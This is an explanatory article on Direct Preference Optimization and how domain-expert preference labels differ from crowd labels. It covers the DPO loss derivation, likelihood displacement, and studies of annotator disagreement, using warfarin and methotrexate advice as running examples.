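# Training language models on expert preferences with Direct Preference Optimization, and how expert feedback differs from crowd labels

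## From crowd comparisons to expert comparisons

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's choices between answers. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the better one and less likely to write answers like the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method at Stanford University in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). In the best-known datasets of that period, the choices came from contractors who needed no training in the subject of the prompt. AI developers have since hired many physicians, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to write and judge answers in their own fields, which raises the question of what a model gains when DPO uses their choices instead.

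### Three stages of training

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages, and a single prompt can show what each stage does. Suppose a patient writes, "I take warfarin, can I also take ibuprofen for my knee?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, while ibuprofen irritates the stomach lining and interferes with platelets. Taking them together raises the risk of serious bleeding, so a pharmacist would normally advise against it.

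In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A model with only this training continues the patient's question as such text tends to continue. The result may be a careful answer, a forum reply based on one relative's experience, or three more questions of the same sort. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that predicting web text is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer wants the model to have learned how common the belief is, without asserting the misconception half the time.

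Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. A pharmacist, or a contractor with a reference book, writes a good reply to the patient, and training raises the probability of each token in that reply, given the question. After thousands of examples on many subjects, the model answers questions instead of continuing them, in roughly the tone and layout of the examples. But the examples contain only good answers, so nothing in them marks a cheerful "yes, just take it with food" as a reply to avoid.

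Preference training supplies that missing half. The fine-tuned model now writes two replies to the patient. One approves the ibuprofen if taken with food, and the other warns about bleeding and suggests asking a pharmacist about paracetamol. A reader marks the second reply as better. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response together form a preference pair. Before DPO, the standard method was to train a reward model on such pairs to score responses, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers, receives scores for them and shifts towards whatever scores well. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on the pairs, using a formula that measures how much the model has changed from a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model.

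One reason to ask people to compare answers instead of writing them is that, as Rafailov and colleagues observe, relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A pharmacist can reject the bad reply about ibuprofen in far less time than it takes to write a good one. Ranking several responses at once also produces more comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labelers between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, though these overlap so heavily that treating them as independent examples made the reward model overfit. Because the responses being compared come from the model, a comparison can also pick out a mistake the model often makes, while a demonstration shows only what the pharmacist would say.

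Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers preferred models with comparison training over models trained on demonstrations alone. The study used reinforcement learning, since DPO did not yet exist, and the labelers whose preferences had shaped the models also did most of the judging. Comparison training also depends on a reader who can tell the two answers apart on the points that matter, and someone who has never heard of the interaction may well prefer the friendly "yes".

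### The early labelers

In early 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built the InstructGPT models, forerunners of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. They tested applicants on their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and their ability to identify harmful output, but not on their knowledge of medicine or law. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI companies collect preference data, reports that about 90% of the labelers had an undergraduate or master's education, three quarters were under 35, and 53% lived in South-East Asia, compared with 17% in the United States. The survey found no such details for GPT-4 and its successors.

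These labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Choosing randomly between two answers would give about 50% agreement, and researchers on an earlier summarization project had agreed with each other 73% of the time, so these figures were respectable for 2022. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the models to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people ...".

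A month later, Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited crowd workers on Upwork and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. The workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at every turn. They made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and another 44,000 in which they tried to provoke harmful output and marked the worse reply. The researchers selected workers by spot-checking their writing, because they guessed that good writers would also be good judges, and did not filter anyone by the quality of their labels. When the researchers later checked about 320 comparisons, they agreed with the crowd workers only about 63% of the time, which they called poor.

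These numbers are not a valid basis for ranking the two workforces, because OpenAI's figures measure agreement among labelers, while Anthropic's measure agreement between labelers and researchers. Neither company's figures measure accuracy, since two people can agree on a wrong answer for the same reason.

Bai and colleagues wanted tasks "as intuitive and familiar as possible" rather than technical ones, because they expected human feedback to help most where people's judgments are easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules. They told workers that lying is not helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses with broken web links.

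In one of their examples, a user asks how a US presidential election works. In one reply, the assistant admits it doesn't know and suggests a web search. In the other, it explains the Electoral College fluently but says there are 270 electors and a candidate needs 250 to win, when the correct numbers are 538 and 270. Anthropic's preference model, a reward model trained on the crowd's choices, strongly favored the fluent reply. The researchers had written both replies by hand, and they suspected that the model did badly partly because they had trained it only on machine-written text. So the example is weak evidence about the crowd workers. Still, the same kind of error could occur with the warfarin question, where the wrong reply may be the more confident and agreeable of the two.

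### Why developers began paying specialists

Comparing answers on familiar tasks was no longer enough once people used models for contracts, diagnoses and large pieces of software. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Nvidia's Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave this as their reason for recruiting specialist annotators. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reports in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), its version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Programming was an exception because a computer can automatically check whether code runs, so a model can improve by trial and error. Financial analyses and advertisements have no such test. According to the article, developers therefore began paying professionals billions of dollars in total to explain what good work in their fields looks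 like.

The shift was abrupt at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In September 2025 it laid off at least 500 people from its data annotation team, most of them "generalist AI tutors", according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). The same week it announced a tenfold increase in specialist tutors, in fields including medicine and finance, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026) reported in June that the company had paused hiring specialists.

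The market for expert work kept growing elsewhere. Mercor, a San Francisco firm founded in 2023, places tens of thousands of doctors, lawyers and other professionals in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). The research firm Sacra, in *$350M/year Mercor for human personality*, estimates annualized gross revenue at $1 billion for Mercor and $1.1 billion for its rival Handshake in April 2026. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for paid data work and research studies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

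The $400 in that headline is the top advertised rate for civil rights attorneys. PYMNTS gives $170 an hour for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Typical pay is lower. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), a running count by the job board AITraining.jobs, put the median advertised rate at $50 an hour on December 5, 2026, with most offers between $35 and $150. Rates vary widely even within a single field. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* shows one platform advertising $300 an hour and another $24. At the bottom of the market, a listing for a general *Data Annotator* offers $6 to $10.

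Hourly rates are also a poor guide to income. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That comes to about $133 each, or little more than an hour's work at the $110 average hourly rate that EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) reports for the company.

It is unclear how much of this money buys comparisons. 凤凰网 describes one Mercor project on which several hundred people wrote sample questions, then ideal answers, then long lists of criteria for an ideal answer. Fortune (2026) describes Mercor's contractors grading a model's financial memos and legal briefs against detailed rubrics. A demonstration can be used for SFT, and a rubric can guide a reward model or an automatic grader, without any expert choosing between two responses. Wang and colleagues treat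 the continued hiring of human specialists by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as a sign that their labels remain valuable. The hiring is a sign that the companies expect the labels to be valuable, but it would look much the same if nearly all the value came from demonstrations and rubrics.

### Who counts as an expert

From here on, a domain expert is an annotator chosen for training or work experience in the subject of the prompt, and a crowd worker is a paid annotator recruited without a requirement of expertise in that subject. Both definitions depend on the prompt and on how the annotator was chosen. A cardiologist who compares answers about tenancy law is doing crowd work. A contractor with a pharmacology degree is also doing crowd work, even on pharmacology prompts, if the recruiter never asked about the degree and assigns prompts at random.

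In practice, the line between crowd workers and experts is less clear. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI system that answered questions using a web browser, 56 contractors from Upwork and the data company Surge AI were vetted in a paid trial of several hours, and most had at least an undergraduate degree. A data company today could easily market them as experts, but under the definitions above they were crowd workers, because nobody had matched them to the subjects of the questions.

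The meaning of "expert" has since broadened considerably. Mercor's guide *AI Trainer Salary* lists licensed professionals, senior engineers, and PhD students looking for extra income as candidates for "expert-level" work. Its *Expert Model Trainer* listing, which pays $50 to $140 an hour, is open to any academic or working professional with strong research skills. Prolific has advertised for "AI Training Experts," whom it admits after a 10-to-15-minute test and pays up to about $25 an hour. Nieman Lab reports that a recruiter approached a recent journalism graduate with two internships and a new master's degree for a "writing expert" role.

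All of these people may be good annotators. A doctoral student in pharmacology may know more about warfarin than a dermatologist twenty years out of medical school. But a reader can't tell from "expert-labeled" alone whether a practicing pharmacist or someone who passed a quick test judged the reply about ibuprofen, and a figure like Prolific's 30% depends on how the platform defines an expert. It is more useful to know what qualification was required, who checked it, and whether it matched the prompts.

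### Three questions to keep apart

If a developer trains a model with DPO on "expert preferences" and the model then gives safer advice about drug interactions, a reader might want to draw at least three conclusions.

A developer can test whether DPO added something to SFT by comparing the model before and after the DPO stage, ideally with an extra round of SFT on the chosen answers as a control. A clear gain would be evidence that the training method helped, but it wouldn't show whether crowd workers' labels could have produced the same gain at a tenth of the price.

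Another claim is that expert labels beat crowd labels. To test this, pharmacists and crowd workers label the same pairs, and the developer trains two models that differ only in whose labels they received. This experiment is more expensive and less common than a comparison of DPO with SFT. A DPO-SFT comparison doesn't test the claim, even if its labels came from professionals, though it can be tempting to cite one as evidence.

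A dataset of expert preferences may not contain any comparisons made by experts. A developer can label a pharmacist's written answer as the chosen response and a weaker model's reply as the rejected one. DPO will run on this pair, but the pharmacist has only written a demonstration, and the "preference" is the developer's assumption that the human text is always better. A model trained on thousands of such pairs may learn to prefer safe advice to unsafe advice. It may also learn to imitate the length and tone of pharmacists' writing, which is a much easier way to tell the chosen and rejected responses apart.

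## How DPO turns a comparison into a change in the model

A language model assigns every possible response a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. These products are tiny, so researchers usually work with their logarithms, which are the sums of the tokens' log-probabilities. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.3, has a log-probability of about -120. Adding 1 to a log-probability makes the response about 2.7 times as likely. When a pharmacist chooses between two answers, DPO uses the choice to change the log-probabilities of both.

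### Deriving the loss

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same objective as the older reinforcement-learning method. They began with a model of how people choose. In the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, every response has a hidden score, its reward, and people usually but not always pick the response with the higher reward. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser) and $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$. The probability that a person prefers $y_w$ is then

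$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one reward is higher by 0.5, that response has a 62% chance, and if it is higher by 2, an 88% chance. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference. The model also assumes that a response has the same reward for everyone, so a disagreement between two pharmacists counts as chance, even if they had different patients in mind.

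The next ingredient is a goal for the language model. High reward alone is a poor goal, because a reward learned from a limited set of comparisons is unreliable for text unlike anything people compared. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

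Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same for the reference model. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over prompts from the dataset $D$ and the responses the model writes to them. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over those same responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. Beta controls how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

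This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting the formula into the objective shows that no other model scores higher. For each prompt, the objective becomes $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the model, and the penalty in the second is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies a response's odds against its rival by $e^5$, or about 148.

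Nobody can compute $Z(x)$. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of exactly 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels in the subtraction. What remains is a formula for the probability of a human choice that contains no reward model, only the optimal language model and the reference model. The optimal model is still unknown, so DPO puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in its place, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. Training then looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing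 the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log\sigma(\beta m)\big], \qquad m = \Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\Delta(y)$ is how much the log-probability of response $y$ has changed since the start of training. The margin $m$ is the change for the chosen response minus the change for the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}_{D}$ averages over all pairs in the dataset. For a single pair, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$.

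### One pair, worked through

Training adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss fastest. The gradient gives that direction:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The gradient, written $\nabla_\theta$, is the direction of change in the model's parameters that increases a quantity fastest. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so each step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is a weight that sets how strong this push is for each pair. Before training, the margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, and rises towards 1 as the margin becomes more negative. Training therefore concentrates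 on pairs where the model doesn't yet favor the chosen response by a large margin. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without this weight, the model could degenerate. A drawback of the weight is that it stays high for a mislabeled pair that contradicts the rest of the data, which is one reason researchers have developed corrections for label noise.

Suppose beta is 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, in the example of the patient on warfarin who asks about ibuprofen. The reference model gives the careful reply a log-probability of -120 and the cheerful "yes" -115, so the cheerful reply is about 148 times as likely. A pharmacist chooses the careful one. After some training, the careful reply has risen to -118, a gain of 2, and the cheerful one has fallen to -121, a drop of 6. The margin is therefore 8, or 0.8 after multiplying by beta. The loss has dropped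 from $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$ to $-\log\sigma(0.8) = 0.371$, and the weight from 0.5 to 0.31. The table adds two other possible outcomes of the same training.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | -120 | -115 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | -118 | -121 | 8 | 0.371 | 0.31 |
| Both fall | -123 | -126 | 8 | 0.371 | 0.31 |
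| Small changes | -119 | -116 | 2 | 0.598 | 0.45 |

In the last row the loss has fallen, yet the cheerful reply is still 20 times as likely as the careful one. DPO measures improvement over the reference model, so the loss can fall while the rejected response remains more likely than the chosen one. Here the order flips only once the margin passes 5 and the loss drops below 0.474. If the reference model had favored the cheerful reply by 50 in log-probability instead of 5, the loss would have to fall below 0.007. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) that DPO rarely flips such pairs in practice. Well-known open models of the time, including Llama 2 7B Chat, gave the preferred response the higher probability in fewer than 60% of cases across common preference datasets. These models are old, and the result partly reflects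 length, since longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities whatever their quality.

Even perfect training can leave the order unchanged. Chen and colleagues show that at the optimum

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of raters who prefer $y_w$. If 70% of pharmacists prefer the careful reply, the optimal model makes it 32 times as likely as the cheerful one. If only 60% do, the cheerful reply stays 2.6 times as likely, because so slim a majority does not outweigh the reference model's initial preference. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, derive the same threshold and conclude that DPO and reinforcement learning have different objectives once the reference model is this far off. But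 as they acknowledge, reinforcement learning with the same penalty would also settle on the cheerful reply. The result is a good reason to start from a strong reference model, and a weaker one to prefer reinforcement learning.

The model will almost never write either reply again word for word. A reply with a log-probability of -115 would appear about once in $10^{50}$ attempts. What patients read therefore depends on how training on these two replies changes the probability of similar ones.

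### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The third row of the table has the same margin, loss and weight as the second, although the careful reply has become 20 times *less* likely than before training. The cheerful reply's probability has fallen by a larger factor, and the loss does not favor one outcome over the other.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The loss goes down, and so does the average log-probability of the chosen responses. Since the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, any probability that the chosen and rejected responses lose together must go to other responses. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, for instance the same warning about bleeding in different words, and catastrophic if they are much worse.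 In the warfarin case, a shift toward a third reply suggesting naproxen would be bad, because naproxen carries the same kind of bleeding risk as ibuprofen.

Their smallest experiment, in which they trained models to answer a single prompt with a single token, shows both outcomes. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the tokens that gained probability were variants such as lowercase "yes". When they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

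This happens because a model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and tokens with related meanings tend to have overlapping vectors. Lowering the probability of "Never" therefore lowers the probability of "No" too. The combined update, which raises "No" and lowers "Never", follows the difference between their vectors, in which most of their shared negative meaning cancels out. Tokens whose vectors line up with that difference become more likely, and "Yes" can be one of them.

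The effect can be serious with full-length responses. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse harmful requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt, and an automatic judge ranked refusals above answers. Because the models were already fairly safe, both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs, and another model chose the better refusal. Although the training favoured refusals, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused only 33.4% of the training prompts after DPO, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

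Razin and colleagues devised a similarity score to identify which pairs make the chosen response less likely. It adds up the vectors a model computes while processing each response, takes the inner product of the two totals, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's total. Across subsets of 512 pairs from a standard dataset, higher scores consistently accompanied larger falls in the probability of the chosen responses. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier researchers had suspected mattered, barely predicted these falls. Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the collapse and raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards the chosen response, also prevented the collapse but raised refusal rates less.

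This could be a problem for expert data. As models improve, more of the pairs that reach a specialist will consist of two decent answers with a subtle difference, which are the pairs where a specialist is most useful. If medical answers behave like refusals, training on these pairs is also the most likely to lower the chosen answer's probability. The harm should be greatest where few answers are right. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about mathematics, where several teams have found that DPO tends to reduce performance, and it plausibly applies to drug doses too.

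The penalty for leaving the reference model doesn't rule all this out. In the derivation, that penalty covers every possible response, but Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) show in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the identical DPO loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, both responses have at most 37% of their original probability at the optimum of that objective.

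In their main experiment, Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely in the first pass through the data, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three. With GPT-4 as the judge, the DPO model's win rate against the original model fell from 51.8% after one pass to 34.7% after four. A model trained with a modified loss, designed to resist displacement, kept a win rate of about 51% throughout. Displacement and the decline in win rate occurred together, but the experiment doesn't prove that displacement caused the decline, because the two losses also differ in other ways.

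The SFT term has limits as well. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, used DPO with this term to train a model with 4 billion parameters on machine-made pairs about financial filings. The chosen responses no longer became less likely, but they didn't become more likely either, and over 96% of the margin came from making the rejected responses less likely. The model kept its accuracy at extracting data from filings, but its accuracy at sorting queries into categories, a task the pairs had not covered, fell by 30 percentage points. Yuan did not run a comparison without the SFT term, so he could not say what caused the loss.

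A growing margin is weak evidence that a model has learned to give the expert's preferred answer. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that a large margin can come mostly from making the rejected response less likely, while the chosen response and unrelated responses also become less likely. Developers can easily check for this by plotting the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately.

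### What a pair leaves out

Each DPO training example contains only a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response was preferred. Suppose a patient with rheumatoid arthritis asks how to take methotrexate. One answer is warm, clear and 300 tokens long. It correctly mentions folic acid and regular blood tests, but tells the patient to take 15 mg every day. The usual schedule is once a week, and patients have died after taking the drug daily by mistake. The other answer gives the weekly schedule but is short and stiff. A rheumatologist rejects the long answer because it says "every day", but would have approved the rest of it.

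None of that reasoning reaches the model. *Se-DPO* (2026) notes that the log-ratio for a whole response is a sum of terms for its tokens, and the loss depends only on the total. A model can gain a margin of 8 by making "every day" much less likely at that point in the answer, which is what the rheumatologist wanted, or by making each of the 300 tokens slightly less likely, lowering each token's log-ratio by about 0.027. The loss is the same either way. In practice, each training step makes the advice about folic acid and blood tests less likely along with the dangerous schedule, and makes the shorter answer's stiff wording more likely along with its correct dose. The pair may also be prone to displacement, since Razin and colleagues noticed that in pairs with high similarity scores the rejected response is often the longer one, as it is here.

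The comparison also doesn't record how confident the expert was. A rheumatologist who spotted a potentially fatal error and one who slightly preferred the tone of an answer produce the same label. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing a single person's choice with a unanimous one, but that mistake is easy to make when a dataset has one label per pair. With $\alpha$ equal to 1, their formula makes the chosen response infinitely more likely than the rejected one, so the loss keeps falling as the margin widens, however doubtful the expert was.

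The loss also doesn't account for who made each choice. If a developer mixes 1,000 pairs from rheumatologists with 10,000 from crowd workers and doesn't weight them, ten elevenths of the pairs in the average loss come from the crowd. Nothing in a pair indicates the absolute quality of either answer. If both answers are dangerous, the expert can still mark one as better, and DPO will raise that answer's probability relative to the other's.

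Training on thousands of pairs should help separate correctness from style, but only if the two are unrelated in the data. If friendly answers win about as often as they lose while wrong doses nearly always lose, the pushes on friendliness should roughly cancel and the pushes on doses should add up. *From r to Q* (2024) offers some evidence of this from a single example. It inserted a false claim about a more senior job with a higher salary into a summary, then measured the reward that a DPO-trained model implicitly gave each token, which is beta times the change in that token's log-probability from the reference model. The false words stood out from the rest. In the methotrexate pair, however, style and correctness are linked, and if a model's errors tend to come in its longer answers, training on thousands of pairs will also push it away from long answers.

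*Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for models that read medical images, where a report may be wrong only because it says "left" instead of "right". The researchers trained models with three methods and compared the reward each gave to the medical words in correct chest X-ray reports. DPO gave these words the highest reward of the three in only 14% of reports, whereas equally good methods would each have ranked first in about a third. The researchers' own method, which applies the reward only to the words that decide correctness, ranked first in 59%. For non-medical words, DPO ranked first in 36% of reports, more often than either of the other methods.

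One partial remedy is to make the responses nearly identical. If two methotrexate answers are the same until one says "every day" and the other "once a week", the terms for all the earlier tokens cancel exactly, so the push begins at the error the expert objected to. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues built their pairs this way, editing only the clinically wrong words in the model's own answers. But researchers most often blame similar pairs for displacement. In this study, a second penalty held the model close to the reference model at every token, and removing it lowered a standard score for X-ray reports by 22 points, far more than any other change they tested. Close pairs therefore seem to need stronger protection against side effects.

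### What a separate reward model can do

A separate reward model also loses the rheumatologist's reasons, because a standard reward model trains on the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. But during reinforcement learning it scores new answers, so a judgment about one methotrexate answer can affect answers that no physician has read, including answers with new kinds of mistakes that appear during training. Standard DPO uses only the responses already in the dataset. Its advantage is that developers can compute the gradient exactly instead of estimating it from sampled responses, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

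Scoring new answers is useful only if the scores are right. Anthropic's early preference model, for example, strongly favored the fluent but false account of the Electoral College. Still, a separate reward model seems to handle new wording better. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared separate reward models with DPO's implicit reward, using the same starting models, data and loss. They wrote a few responses agreeing with a statement, marked as chosen, and a few disagreeing, marked as rejected. Both kinds of reward ranked all the original responses correctly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the separate reward models still ranked them all correctly, but the implicit reward got only about 2% right. That is far worse than guessing, so raising the probability of one phrase must have lowered the probability of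 others that meant the same thing.

The gap was smaller in realistic tests. With six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on general chat data, separate reward models were usually more accurate on paraphrased and translated responses, but the implicit reward did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. In another experiment, they trained a model with the implicit reward to recognize routes that visit every point of a network exactly once and return to the start. The model told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks but could not write a single valid route. A DPO-trained model might likewise rank the rheumatologist's two answers correctly and still tell the next patient to take methotrexate "each morning".

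## When expert judgments differ from crowd judgments

DPO trains on a choice the same way no matter who made it, so paying a pharmacist to compare answers makes sense only if she would often choose differently from a crowd worker and her choice would be better to train on. On many prompts nearly everyone picks the same answer, and on some a patient is a better judge than a pharmacist.

Suppose a hundred pharmacists and a hundred crowd workers compare the two replies about warfarin and ibuprofen, and the warning about bleeding wins far more votes among the pharmacists. Some crowd workers may have clicked without reading. Others may have read both replies carefully and chosen the cheerful one because it sounded more certain. Others may have understood the danger but found the warning so cold and convoluted that they doubted a patient would follow it. Collecting more votes would help with the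 careless workers but not with those swayed by a confident tone, and the workers who doubted that patients would follow the warning may be right.

### Why the two groups disagree

Careless clicks are random errors, so they tend to cancel out as labels accumulate. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), a study of labeling mistakes in datasets, found that workers on Mechanical Turk agreed with one another 60.5% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.07, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Experts reached a kappa of 0.85, though the comparison is a little unfair to the workers because the experts had first reconciled their differences. Still, workers with more experience produced better labels, which fits the idea that many of the mistakes came from haste or unfamiliarity with the task.

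A systematic error is one that most of a group makes in the same direction, so more labels from that group only make the wrong answer look more certain. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example. Three experts, a group of crowd workers and several language models rated 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. Using four rating schemes, they all answered the same 21 questions, such as how far the supporter had validated the other person's emotions. The crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21.

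In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts called this dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as something everybody goes through. One crowd worker agreed, but another thought the line validated the person's emotions, a third thought it showed understanding, and a fourth thought it encouraged the person to say more. Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowd workers give supporters credit for good intentions. Averaging the crowd's ratings did not raise their agreement with the experts to the level the experts reached among themselves. An hour of training, which the workers on one dataset had received, did not do so either.

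When people can't check the content of an answer, they may judge it by its fluency, length and confidence. *Style Over Substance* (2023) compared ratings of answers with and without deliberate flaws, using Elo scores, the rating system from chess. In the crowd workers' ratings, short answers with several major factual errors scored 955 and short correct answers scored 963, which means the correct answer would win about 51% of the time. Experts were better at catching the errors, though they missed some, and they favored long answers more strongly than the crowd did. More recently, *But it sounded confident*, a study of how lay users judge medical advice from a chatbot, found strong agreement with accurate advice but also notable agreement with some of the inaccurate advice.

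People can also disagree because they want different things. *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams* starts from earlier evaluations in which experts found ChatGPT's answers about radiation risk comparable to those of official institutions. When 328 patients in the United States, Switzerland and Lebanon rated both sets of answers without knowing the source, they preferred ChatGPT's by 0.70 points on a seven-point scale for satisfaction, 0.65 for trust and 0.51 for reassurance. If the experts were right that the content was about equally good, the patients cared about how the answers were presented, and their preference was not a mistake for experts to correct.

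It is often hard to tell whether a preference reflects a factual mistake or a reasonable wish. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a small exploratory study in urban India, showed people two chatbots: Max, which prescribed medicine, and Verity, which gave accurate advice and declined to prescribe. Among participants with more education, 64% chose Verity, compared with only 28% of those with less. Several participants felt that a consultation without a prescription had no value, and that rest did not count as treatment. Wanting something done about an illness is reasonable, but believing that only a prescription can do it is a factual error, and a single vote for Max may reflect both.

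### Translators and writers

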